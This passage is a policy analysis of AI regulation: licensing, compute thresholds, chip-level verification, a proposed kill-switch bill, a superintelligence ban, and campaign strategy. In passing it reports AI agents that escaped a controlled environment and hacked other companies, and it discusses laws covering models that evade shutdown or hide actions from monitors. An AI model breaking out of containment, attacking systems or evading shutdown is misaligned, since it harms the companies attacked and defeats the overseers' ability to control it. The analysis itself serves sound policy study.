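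The simulated attack on the power grid, which raised the forecast chance of a license from 8 to 82 percent, was more frightening than the hack of Hugging Face. Legislators may also need more time, so the absence of a license five months after the hack is weak evidence against that forecast. It does count against the simpler belief that any widely publicized AI incident will quickly bring regulation.

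Opinion polls don't show a jump in public concern either. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026 in which 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In September, after the attack, 64 percent told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The pollsters asked different questions, so the attack may have changed opinion without either figure showing it. But a large majority was already worried before the attack, and Congress had not acted.

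### The midterms and the president's veto

Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of respondents in one exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Many of these respondents may have been thinking about electricity bills or local construction, since voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, so the poll doesn't show that they wanted licensing. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a seat in the House.

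The new majorities take office in January 2027. They will need at least four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House.

Winning Congress may therefore raise a bill's chance of reaching the president much more than its chance of becoming law. Suppose a strong licensing bill had a 5 percent chance of reaching him before the election and has a 30 percent chance now, and he would let one in ten such bills become law. Its chance of adoption rises from 0.5 to 3 percent. That is a sixfold increase, but a funder who looked only at the new majorities might estimate a chance closer to 30 percent. A weaker bill could gain more if Trump were willing to sign it. Owen Daniels of CSET suggested to AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework,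 though he thought it would be hard to do this and still satisfy their voters.

Trahan announced floor preemption 16 days after the election, when her party no longer needed Republicans to pass a bill in the next House. The timing fits the idea that the election strengthened her position. But she had faced objections to preemption since June, when 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze and an advocacy group ran advertisements in her home state. She might have changed the clause even if Democrats had lost. A good test would be to check whether other Democrats who had accepted preemption also changed their position after November 3, including those who had faced no such pressure.

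In December, AP still found no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain, and lawmakers had not settled the question of preemption. Nat Purser of AVERI told AP that she was more optimistic about federal regulation than a year earlier because the public was more engaged and states were passing more laws. She is not a neutral forecaster, since her group wants mandatory audits, but more decision-makers do now have a reason to make a deal. The RAND panel's doubts about federal action date from early 2025, before these developments.

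### How many lessons are in nine cases?

The nine measures in the first table amount to fewer than nine independent tests, because Wiener wrote two, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote two more, and Trump's views affected most of the federal ones. If his opposition alone explains why mandatory clearance, the 2025 testing bill and the FRONTIER Act haven't taken effect, we learn much less from them about licensing than about one president, since a different president might have signed all three.

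They are also the measures that people remember. Among the 558 federal AI bills that Le and colleagues counted, hundreds drew little attention, and some famous proposals may have had unusually strong support and opposition. Narrower bills can do better. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on intimate images published without consent, and Trump signed it in May 2025, as Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) records. That success is weak evidence about the prospects of a training license, which would cost a few powerful companies far more.

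Only the EU case comes from outside the United States. Its legislators don't face a presidential veto or a filibuster, and they adopted a lower compute threshold than any in the American bills in the table. This might mean that American institutions are the main obstacle to adoption, or that Europe had fewer large AI developers to object.

Hindsight helps even less with as-if-adopted ratings, because no developer ever had to undergo SB-1047's audits. SB 53 is easier to judge, because researchers can compare the safety plans developers have published since January 2026 with what those developers then did. If Congress overrides SB 53 in 2027, researchers will have little more than a year of evidence.

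## Proposals that cannot be implemented as written

Some proposals demand something that nobody can do, or that nobody can do yet, and an analyst can find this flaw before adoption. Their as-if-adopted rating should be low even if every legislator supports them. The rating may rise later if engineers build the missing tool or drafters delete the impossible clause.

### Four kinds of infeasibility

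| What is wrong | Example | What could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The measure is impossible in principle | A lending model must satisfy two definitions of fairness that conflict | Choosing one definition |
| The tools don't exist yet | Under a treaty, chips must prove how much training each country has done | Research, and time to replace older chips |
| No existing body could run it | The federal government must audit every frontier model, but no agency has the staff | Money, legal authority and recruitment |
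| It works but covers too few actors | Developers must be able to shut down their models, but other people have downloaded copies | Wider coverage, or control at a different point |

The fairness conflict follows from arithmetic. Suppose a bank uses a model to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. There are two groups of 1,000 applicants, and 500 would default in the first and 200 in the second. The model flags 80 percent of the defaulters and 20 percent of everyone else in each group, so its error rates are equal. It flags 500 people in the first group, of whom 400 would default, and 320 in the second, of whom 160 would. A flagged applicant therefore has an 80 percent chance of defaulting in the first group and a 50 percent chance in the second.

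A law could require a bank's model for predicting loan defaults to have the same error rates for two groups of borrowers, or it could require that flagged borrowers in both groups be equally likely to default. No bank could meet both requirements unless the two groups defaulted equally often or the model never flagged anyone who would have repaid. A bigger budget for the regulator wouldn't help, because the conflict is mathematical.

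In Lawford-Smith's terms, the treaty faces only a temporary hard constraint, because researchers may still build the tools it needs. Poor coverage is the easiest flaw to miss, because every company the law covers may fully comply while someone else causes the harm.

### Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing

Soon after Biden's executive order of October 2023, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined four popular proposals for the United States in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They asked whether anyone could comply with each proposal and whether compliance would reduce the targeted harm at a reasonable cost. They mostly set aside whether Congress would pass the proposals.

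Under one definition, a measure is technically feasible only if experts agree on a method for carrying it out. A rule that every AI system must explain its decisions does not meet this definition, because researchers disagree about which method to use. The available methods also work poorly on the most advanced systems, and requiring explanations may make a system less accurate.

| Proposal | Technical obstacle | Institutional obstacle |
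|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers may be unable to collect the information | Agencies need experts who can choose what to ask for and check the answers |
| Registration | The criteria may not track risk | Agencies face large volumes, evasion and problems of coordination |
| Licensing | It is hard to write standards that don't depend on how people use a model | Someone has to supervise the license holders and enforce the terms |
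| Auditing | It is hard to find uniform criteria that an agency can apply | Auditors have to stay independent |

Disclosure has become easier since then. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require safety plans and incident reports, which developers can mostly write from what they already know. The European Commission can now also check what developers tell it, though it still needs enough qualified staff to do so.

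Registration based on compute now looks easier to administer, but compute has become a poorer guide to risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that Biden's order showed that a government can administer a reporting rule based on compute. A high threshold also keeps the number of entries small. However, nobody tested whether developers with something to hide would report accurately.

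Licensing proposals have made little progress because no American agency has had to write a licensing standard for a general-purpose model. Drafters could make the standard easier to write by limiting it to catastrophic risks. It would not have to cover everything from hiring to medical advice, but the agency would still need reliable tests for the catastrophic risks.

Guha and colleagues found no agency well placed to audit AI systems, and they considered the independence of private auditors notoriously hard to guarantee. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, it would respond to both concerns by having a new under secretary of commerce for AI security license the auditors, according to WLRN.

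An audit's feasibility also depends on its purpose. Ansari cites a scheme by Miles Brundage and colleagues with four levels of assurance. An audit at the highest level would detect a developer that was actively deceiving its auditors, but Brundage and colleagues concede that this isn't feasible yet. A law that required it would fail today, but an auditor can already check whether a developer followed its own published plan.

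Guha and colleagues advise against creating a new super-agency for AI, which is roughly what the Sanders-Casar bill proposes. They would start with reporting of harmful incidents and oversight of outside auditors.

### What has to be true for compute rules to work

A compute threshold such as the EU's works only if someone can measure or report training compute reliably. It must also separate riskier models from safer ones, and keep doing so as the technology changes. Ansari sees problems with all three requirements. The EU and Biden's order both relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them or to find unreported training runs.

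A national regulator can partly make up for this by demanding records and punishing false statements. A government that signs a treaty has no such power over its rivals' developers, so treaty proposals often depend on chips that can supply the proof. Ansari reviewed 20 methods of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI hardware, and rated how close each is to working. Some methods have versions at different stages. The table gives the main examples.

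| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud companies' billing records, rough monitoring of power use, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Engineers have work to do, but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers, a registry of chips, software that checks a chip's location |
| Needs research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Tamper-resistant meters inside chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches inside chips |
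| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Training runs that can't start until several parties approve them cryptographically |

A mechanism can be ready to deploy but untested against cheating. Software can recognize AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but researchers got this result in settings where nobody was trying to hide. Even if the software were as accurate in other settings, it would mainly help inspectors decide where to look. Suppose 100 of 10,000 large computing jobs are undeclared training runs, and the software classifies 95 percent of each kind of job correctly. It would flag 95 jobs that were undeclared training runs and 495 that were not.

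Ansari names six mechanisms as the core of treaty verification. Two are available now: inspectors could start work, and governments can restrict chipmaking equipment and watch for new chip factories. The other four, which include meters and off-switches inside chips, need research. Governments could begin with a treaty that limits large declared data centers and sends inspectors to them, then add checks inside the chips later. The early version would be weaker at finding undeclared sites and couldn't monitor the declared ones continuously.

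Ansari's standard is that cheating should cost a company more than complying, and that a government that cheats should leave evidence for inspectors to find. The hardware could meet this standard without being tamper-proof. International nuclear inspections work on a similar principle.

These ratings are one researcher's judgment of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private. The ratings also largely leave out political obstacles. For example, many governments would refuse to buy chips that a foreign power could switch off, no matter how well the switch worked.

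### How well compute tracks capability

Even if regulators could measure compute perfectly, a fixed threshold would cover some models it shouldn't and miss some it should cover. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace it grows tenfold in 20 months, so the threshold soon covers models well behind the frontier.

Better methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less training. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed halves every year. A developer who needed 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026, twice the FRONTIER Act's threshold, could match that model in 2028 with 5 × 10^25, half the threshold. Developers can also build on a capable existing model, or improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer during use. A count of training operations may capture little or none of this. Sara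 Hooker, whom Ansari quotes, calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

Regulators therefore have reasons both to raise and to lower the threshold. One group of researchers recommends that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations as models grow. Falling computing requirements are a reason to lower it, but a much lower threshold would burden many harmless academic and business projects. The yearly adjustment in the Sanders-Casar bill allows the threshold to change but doesn't settle whether to raise or lower it.

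Compute is still a sensible way to choose which developers to examine first, but being below the threshold is poor evidence that a model is safe. An analyst can account for this when rating the training license. If models above the threshold account for 70 percent of the total danger and the license halves the danger from those models, it removes 35 percent of the total. If they account for only 40 percent by 2030, the same license removes 20 percent, even if its inspectors are just as good.

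### A kill switch for some models

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill for an off switch in July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a company only if it met all of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing at cloud prices, or a product that includes one.
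- It lets other people use the system through a hosted service or something similar.
- It earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year.

The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. Companies would also have to report incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the department could order a shutdown or a milder step, and could fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

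Most of what the bill requires is technically feasible, because a company that runs a model on servers it controls can stop running it. Shutdown is harder when a power company or a hospital depends on the model, so the bill requires the department to consider gentler steps, such as limiting use or switching to a backup. The timetable is less realistic. The department would have 90 days to update the definitions of who is covered and write the duties, but 180 days to publish its voluntary standards for shutting a model down. Companies might therefore have to build a shutdown switch three months before they saw the government's advice on how to do it.

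The bill's main weakness is its coverage of downloaded models. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run a copy that its developer can't switch off. The bill requires the department to consider how companies release weights when it updates the definitions, but it contains no specific duty for such copies. According to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu wanted the bill passed quickly because "advanced closed-weight models", whose weights companies keep to themselves, were already hacking other companies. The bill suits that problem fairly well, as long as analysts rate it as a rule for a few large companies' hosted models and not as an off switch for all AI.

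The $100 million threshold would also exempt models that use more computation as cloud prices fell. If prices halved, a model could use twice as much computation and remain exempt, just as capable models were coming to need less.

A gap in the definition of an incident could matter more. Incidents include cases where a model interferes with a shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, except during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled environment before they hacked another company. The department could argue that the test ended when the models got out, and OpenAI could reply that everything the models did was part of a test. Drafters could prevent this dispute by adding that the exception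 ends as soon as a model affects anything outside the test environment.

The sponsors also describe a broader power than the bill contains. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the department could act against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the bill the department must first find that an incident has occurred. Concealment counts as an incident, so the department wouldn't have to wait for deaths, but it couldn't use this power against a dangerous model that had behaved well so far.

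### What the superintelligence ban would forbid

The Sanders-Casar bill's definition of the systems it would ban changed between the announcement and the introduction. The summary of September 3, 2026 included any system that matched or exceeded human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. OpenAI released Astra that same day, and the company's president said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). People could therefore have argued that the ban would cover a model already on sale.

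The bill introduced later that month has a higher threshold. The Standard describes it as covering AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, and Cappelletti also reports that a system must exceed human ability to be covered.

Officials would still need a test, so they would have to choose the fields, decide whether to compare the model with an average person or an expert, and settle how many fields count as "most". They could do this, though any choice would be disputed. Timing is a bigger problem, because a developer can measure a model's abilities only once training is under way but wants to know beforehand whether the project could lead to prison.

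The ban also covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that directly, so officials would have to infer it from narrower abilities. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a report from Hong Kong, lists several that the bill treats as warning signs of superintelligence, including evading shutdown commands, making unauthorized cyberattacks, improving weapons of mass destruction and repeated self-improvement. By this account, the bill bans systems that show these signs as well as superintelligence itself.

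Officials could test for these abilities more easily, but the list may already cover existing models, since the agents that hacked Hugging Face carried out an unauthorized cyberattack. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and Tom's Guide reports that the agency could order a system modified, disconnected from the internet or made inoperative. A developer might therefore be able to repair a model instead of destroying it, if the developer could show that the capability was gone. An analyst should rate two versions of the ban, one that applies only to some future system and one that applies to models in use today, because the two would have very different costs and benefits.

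### Can one country constrain the frontier?

A law with clear definitions and capable inspectors can still fail to reach the developers who matter. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) argues that any national limit on frontier development would have this problem, because researchers publish the necessary knowledge, anyone can buy or rent computing power, and institutions in dozens of countries are developing AI. A developer that disliked its own country's rules could move abroad or release its model openly. Koonin accepts that a country can regulate how people within its borders use AI, for instance in hiring or medicine.

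Koonin doesn't think a treaty to restrain AI development would work. Inspectors enforcing a nuclear treaty can look for uranium and enrichment plants, but training an AI model on rented machines looks from the outside like running a weather forecast. Governments also tend to break agreements that become burdensome, and AI's military value would make this one especially tempting to break. Restraint would also mean giving up better medicines and faster economic growth, so he doubts that any government could keep it up for long.

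These objections affect different parts of an expected-value calculation. Self-interest makes governments less likely to sign or comply. The benefits of AI make a treaty less likely to stay in force. Poor verification reduces what the treaty would achieve even if every government signed it.

The main reply is that frontier development is much more concentrated than this suggests. Koonin himself notes that a small number of private companies do it. Ansari adds that TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominate production of the most advanced logic chips, and that governments already restrict exports of the lithography machines chipmakers need from ASML, a Dutch company. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips. Very large data centers also use a lot of power and give off heat, which inspectors could look for.

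Koonin's argument is strong for small training runs and copies of existing models. But his example of a hidden project is a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster, which is weak evidence about whether anyone could hide the largest training runs. The chip supply chain is concentrated, but no one country controls it, because the leading chipmaker is in Taiwan and the chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands. A handful of governments acting together could probably slow frontier AI development, at least for a while. Ansari roughly estimates that their leverage over chip manufacturing could fade by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one.

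A national law can also be worthwhile without constraining everyone. Suppose domestic developers account for 60 percent of the danger and a licensing law halves their share, removing 30 percent of the total. If some work moves abroad and adds back 10 points, the law still removes 20. If the law gives the lead to reckless foreign developers and that adds 40 points, the total danger rises by 10. Koonin fears something like this, and calls regulation that slows only Western developers "strategic abdication". He may be right, but his claim is about the law's effects, so it belongs in the as-if-adopted rating and is not evidence about whether the law will pass.

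Koonin would instead require American developers to keep detailed safety records that a government body could see in confidence. He would spend more on defenses against AI-enabled attacks and on research into how models work internally, which could eventually make them easier to inspect. Internationally, he favors narrow agreements modeled on the screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Guha and colleagues similarly suggest that, for biological weapons, controlling the laboratories and materials needed to make a pathogen may work better than controlling capable models if the models are spreading faster.

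### From a flaw to a decision

An analyst who finds that a proposal can't work as written should name the missing condition precisely enough that people could tell when it had been met. "Verification is immature" is too vague. Engineers could work on a more specific problem, such as "Nobody has shown that a meter inside a chip can count training operations correctly when the chip's owner wants a false count."

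She then estimates when someone could meet the condition, how likely that is and what it would cost. The estimate should include the time it takes for a tool to spread as well as the time to invent it. She can then choose one or more of these responses:

| Response | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Reject the proposal | Nobody can meet the condition in time, and no useful version works without it |
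| Redraft it | Another version does most of the good with existing tools and institutions |
| Delay the duty until the condition is met | The tool will probably work, but nobody knows when |
| Fund the missing tool | It would help several proposals, and nobody else has enough reason to pay for it |

If a law imposes a duty only once a technical tool works, it has to specify who decides that the tool works. If the companies that would bear the duty also control the tool's development, they have a reason never to finish it. An independent laboratory could test the tool, and the law could set a date for Congress to reconsider if the tool still doesn't work.

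### Metering a training run

Supporters of the training license might want a rule that, from 2027, developers must use meters built into their chips to prove that every training run above 10^26 operations had a license. This rule cannot be implemented until most of the chips that developers use for training have trustworthy meters. Some chips already count their own operations, but their makers designed the counters for finding bugs, not for checking on a dishonest owner.

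Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, which would then take another four years to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, the rule would become practical between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Governments may have lost much of their leverage over chipmakers by then, so starting even two years late could be harmful.

The price is harder to estimate because Ansari's study doesn't cover how much the meters would add to the cost of chips. It does cover a simpler tool, software that estimates a chip's location from how quickly the chip answers known servers, which would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Because meters require new hardware, the analyst shouldn't use that figure for them and would have to ask chipmakers for an estimate.

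A rule that requires developers to use meters on their chips could become workable later, but developers couldn't comply with it in 2027. Its drafter could revise it to use what is available now. Cloud companies would hand over usage records, inspectors would visit the large data centers that developers own, and false reports would bring heavy fines. Developers would have to use meters only on new chips, and only after an independent laboratory had approved the meters.

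To use invented numbers, suppose complete verification is worth 20 points a year and records and inspections are worth 12. Suppose also that there is a 70 percent chance that meters will be working and widespread after seven years, and that otherwise they never will be.

| Version of the rule | Expected value over ten years |
|---|---|
| Meters only | 0.7 × 3 × 20 = 42 |
| Records and inspections only | 10 × 12 = 120 |
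| Records and inspections, with meters added if they work | 120 + 0.7 × 3 × 8 = 137 |

Most of the value comes from the redraft. Paying for research that brought the meters a year sooner would add 5.6 points (0.7 × 8). Ansari advises governments to fund missing tools rather than pass laws as if the tools already existed. This is a good argument against the original rule but a weaker one against the delayed duty, because a chipmaker may not finish a meter that no customer will ever have to use.

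The research would be worth more to supporters of a treaty. Inspectors would have less access to a rival country's data centers, so records and inspections there might be worth only 4 points a year. Getting the meters a year earlier would then add 11.2 points, twice what it adds to the national rule.

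## The effects of proposing what cannot pass now

Some rules depend on hardware that engineers haven't finished, but a training license mainly needs votes. Some of its supporters think the way to win those votes is to keep proposing it. Critics reply that this would hurt bills that could pass today. In the earlier comparison of a license campaign with a disclosure campaign, the better choice depended on how much the license campaign hurt the disclosure law, and the figure for that harm was only illustrative. Researchers have measured similar side effects in other movements, but apparently not for AI.

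### What a hopeless bill can do

A bill with no chance of passing this year can still change minds. Reporters write about it, legislators have to say what they think, and people who privately favored the idea learn that others agree. It can also make a weaker bill, such as Anthropic's draft, look moderate. Even if nobody's opinion changes, drafters can find the mistakes in their text and have a corrected version ready if an accident makes passage possible.

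There is some evidence that opinion about very strict AI policy can change. In survey experiments described in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections were more likely than a control group to support a complete stop to AI development and use. Even in the control group, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats supported a ban. The result suggests that incidents can persuade people, but it is unclear whether campaigners can, because the participants did not read a call for a ban.

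### What it can cost

Congressional offices have little time for AI. If a group's first request is a treaty to halt development, the staff may not read its comments on a disclosure bill. This matters more to a group that advises legislators in private than to one that organizes marches. Opponents can also use the treaty proposal against the disclosure bill by telling voters that disclosure is the first step toward a ban. And a lawyer who spends a year drafting a licensing bill can't spend that year on whistleblower protections that might pass.

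A strict demand may also divide people who could have worked together. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Two months later, a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls both of them "Pause letters" and reports that many AI ethics researchers were outraged. Almost all the critics complained that the letters neglected the harms AI was already doing. Some pointed out that several signatories ran AI companies and could have paused on their own. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the second letter "openly regulatory interference."

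Some of these critics would presumably have supported audits or disclosure rules, so their anger was a real setback. But they objected mainly to who had signed the letters and which harms the letters left out, and the second letter contained no call for a pause. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the strictness of a demand drives allies away.

### Two experiments on radical groups

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. Studies of real movements have found conflicting results on whether radical flanks help or hurt moderates, partly because a group may turn radical when the moderates are already winning. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to read about different groups.

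The first experiment, on animal rights, had 1,116 participants. Everyone read about one activist group and then another. Depending on the participant, the first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals. Its activists either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, doused meat trucks with blood and in some cases advocated violence. Everyone read about the same second group, which was moderate and demonstrated peacefully against cruelty.

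The second experiment, with 1,656 participants, did the same for the climate movement. Participants first read about a group that wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its activists either marched, or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. The table shows average support for the moderate group that participants read about second.

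| What the first group was like | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful tactics, moderate demand | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Peaceful tactics, radical demand | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, moderate demand | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical tactics, radical demand | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics helped the moderates a little. Average support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second. Each gain is about 0.14 standard deviations, so a typical person who read about radical tactics supported the moderates more than about 56 percent of those who read about peaceful ones did. In the climate experiment, willingness to sign the moderates' petition or attend their event also rose, from 48.9 to 53.1. Simpson and colleagues think the contrast made the moderates look less extreme, so people identified with them more and therefore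 supported them more. But they measured these perceptions without manipulating them, so some people may have identified with the moderates because they already supported them.

Radical demands had no clear effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. This result is more relevant to a training license, because the license's supporters mostly write papers and lobby. The best comparison for them is between the first two rows, where the tactics are peaceful and only the demand changes. Support was higher with the radical demand in both experiments, by 0.22 and 1.8 points, but differences of that size could be due to chance. If the groups were of equal size, the true effect in the climate experiment could plausibly be between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 5.5. The data also don't establish that tactics matter more than demands, because the gap between the two effects could be due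 to chance in both experiments.

The radical group's demand greatly reduced support for the group itself. In the animal rights experiment, support for it was 4.46 when it wanted better farms and 2.53 when it wanted an end to eating animals. That drop was about twice the drop from using radical tactics, and nearly nine times the 0.22 points that the moderates may have gained. Such a loss matters to an organization that needs members or donations, even if it cares only about the movement as a whole.

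Simpson and colleagues found no sign that radical tactics reduced support for climate policies or people's willingness to eat less meat, and they found similar effects among Republicans and Democrats. But participants read about both groups within minutes, which probably made the contrast sharper than it would be in real life. Nobody tried to convince them that the two groups were the same, as an opponent would. Everyone also read about some other group before the moderate one, so the experiments can't show whether the moderates would have done better with no radical group.

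### How much of this applies to AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind on AI demands. A proposed ban on superintelligence could plausibly make audits look mild, since psychologists have studied contrast effects for decades, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Most people have a settled idea of what normal farming or driving looks like, but few have one for AI regulation, so a radical demand might change their sense of what is normal or make the subject seem strange.

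The moderate option may also come from a different kind of group. Anthropic's draft is a company's proposal, and the public may not see Anthropic as part of the same movement as the campaigners for a license. Simpson and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends beyond a single movement.

The bigger difference is that the participants were online workers answering a survey, whereas a few hundred legislators will decide what happens to a license, and lobbyists will tell them which groups work together. Most Americans already thought there was too little regulation, so a lack of public support isn't the main obstacle, and a gain of 4 points on a survey scale might not change any legislator's vote.

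A funder should therefore start by assuming that a peaceful campaign for a license has a side effect near zero, and allow for a moderate effect in either direction. A better estimate would not cost much. Researchers could have each participant read about a group that wants a treaty, a license or a disclosure law, or about no group. A week later, they would ask what participants think of an audit bill. Half the participants would also read an opponent's claim that audits lead to bans. Detecting an effect as small as 0.14 standard deviations would take about 800 people for each version being compared. Measuring the loss of credibility with congressional staff would be harder, because there are fewer of them and they rarely answer surveys.

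### Waiting for a window

A proposal can also fail for years and then pass within weeks. The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain this in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), using 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transportation policy in the late 1970s. In his account, problems gain and lose attention, specialists work on solutions, and politics changes with elections and the public mood, all mostly independently of each other. A policy window opens when a problem becomes urgent or the politics shifts. A law can then pass if someone connects the problem to a solution that politicians are willing to adopt.

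Opportunities to pass a law often end before anyone could write a good bill from scratch. Years of speeches, hearings and failed bills can therefore help by getting people used to an idea beforehand, which Kingdon called "softening up". But he also found that specialists drop ideas that seem unworkable, clash with their values, or look unlikely to fit the budget or win public acceptance. His theory is a reason to keep improving a licensing proposal that could work but lacks votes, though it offers less hope for one that nobody knows how to administer.

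The economist Milton Friedman wrote in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around." He thought the job of people like him was to develop alternatives and keep them available until the politically impossible became inevitable. He had argued for floating exchange rates since the early 1950s, and the major economies adopted them in 1973, after the system of fixed rates broke down.

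People have used ready-made ideas in other cases too. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed an agency to protect borrowers in 2007, and Congress created one in 2010, after the financial crisis. In April 2008, Treasury officials wrote a plan for buying troubled assets from banks, and that October Congress approved $700 billion for the purpose. The Treasury then spent much of the first money on bank shares instead, so the plan didn't determine how the government used its new powers. In AI policy, Obernolte and Trahan could introduce the FRONTIER Act within days of the Hugging Face attack because they already had a draft.

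These cases show that preparation can help, but not how often, because people forget the hundreds of drafts that never became law. To estimate the odds, someone would have to list the proposals that were ready before a set of crises and count how many passed. The FRONTIER Act also shows that having a problem and a draft ready isn't always enough, since the president and the House leadership didn't want a law.

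A crisis can just as easily help a bad draft pass. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in 2005 that Congress did something similar with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In her view, legislators in a hurry adopted corporate governance rules that advocates had long promoted, although the available research gave little reason to think the rules would work.

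This risk may be the best reason to prepare a good draft. In the earlier example of a license that might pass after a severe incident, a careful version was worth 120 points more than one written in a panic. If Congress would pass whichever version was ready, having the careful one ready would add 9.6 points (a 10 percent chance of an incident × an 80 percent chance of passage after one × 120 points), even though it would make a license no more likely to pass. That is over six times what the earlier drafting campaign gained by making passage more likely.

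### Trying to change what governments want

In December 2022, many people who feared an AI catastrophe thought slowing AI was hopeless, and planned to build a safe system before someone else built a dangerous one. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that not building the dangerous machine was an obvious option that deserved at least some thought. She saw a double standard in how her colleagues responded to enormous technical problems by working harder, but treated political difficulty as a reason not to start. She pointed out that societies have held back valuable technologies before, including human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering.

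Grace's argument holds even if the odds are low, as long as nobody had tried hard enough to know that the chance of success was negligible and even a partial slowdown would help. A series of serious, well-funded attempts that failed to slow any developer would count against it, as would a slowdown among careful developers that let reckless ones overtake them. Slowing AI became a much more common goal among safety researchers around the time she published, but ChatGPT had come out three weeks earlier, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to her.

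The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, has written a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would forbid training another model on that scale. Anyone with more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, and the halt could last for decades.

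Scher and colleagues say the political will for their proposal doesn't exist. They want a text ready for when world leaders become alarmed, and they expect leaders who understood the danger to act, since even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate them. So they assume the proposal has almost no chance of adoption now but a good chance later, if leaders come to share their view of the risk.

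The second assumption is the weaker one. Leaders might accept that the danger is real and still refuse, because each side expects the other to cheat or thinks it can manage the danger better by staying ahead. If several governments publicly accepted a 10 percent risk of extinction and none of them would negotiate, that would count heavily against the strategy. Evidence that developers could reliably make advanced AI safe would also count against it, because the harms of a long halt would then far outweigh the benefits. The Sanders-Casar bill would commit the United States to seeking an agreement, which is some progress for the treaty campaign, but nobody has shown that the campaign caused it.

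Like other compute thresholds, the treaty's limits go out of date as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If governments adopted the treaty in 2028 with its 2025 limits, a legal training run of 10^24 operations could produce a model as capable as one trained with about 2.7 × 10^25 operations in 2025. Negotiators could lower the limits, but inspectors would then have to watch much smaller groups of chips. Funders of such a draft should therefore expect to pay for regular revisions.

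### Planning for more than one future

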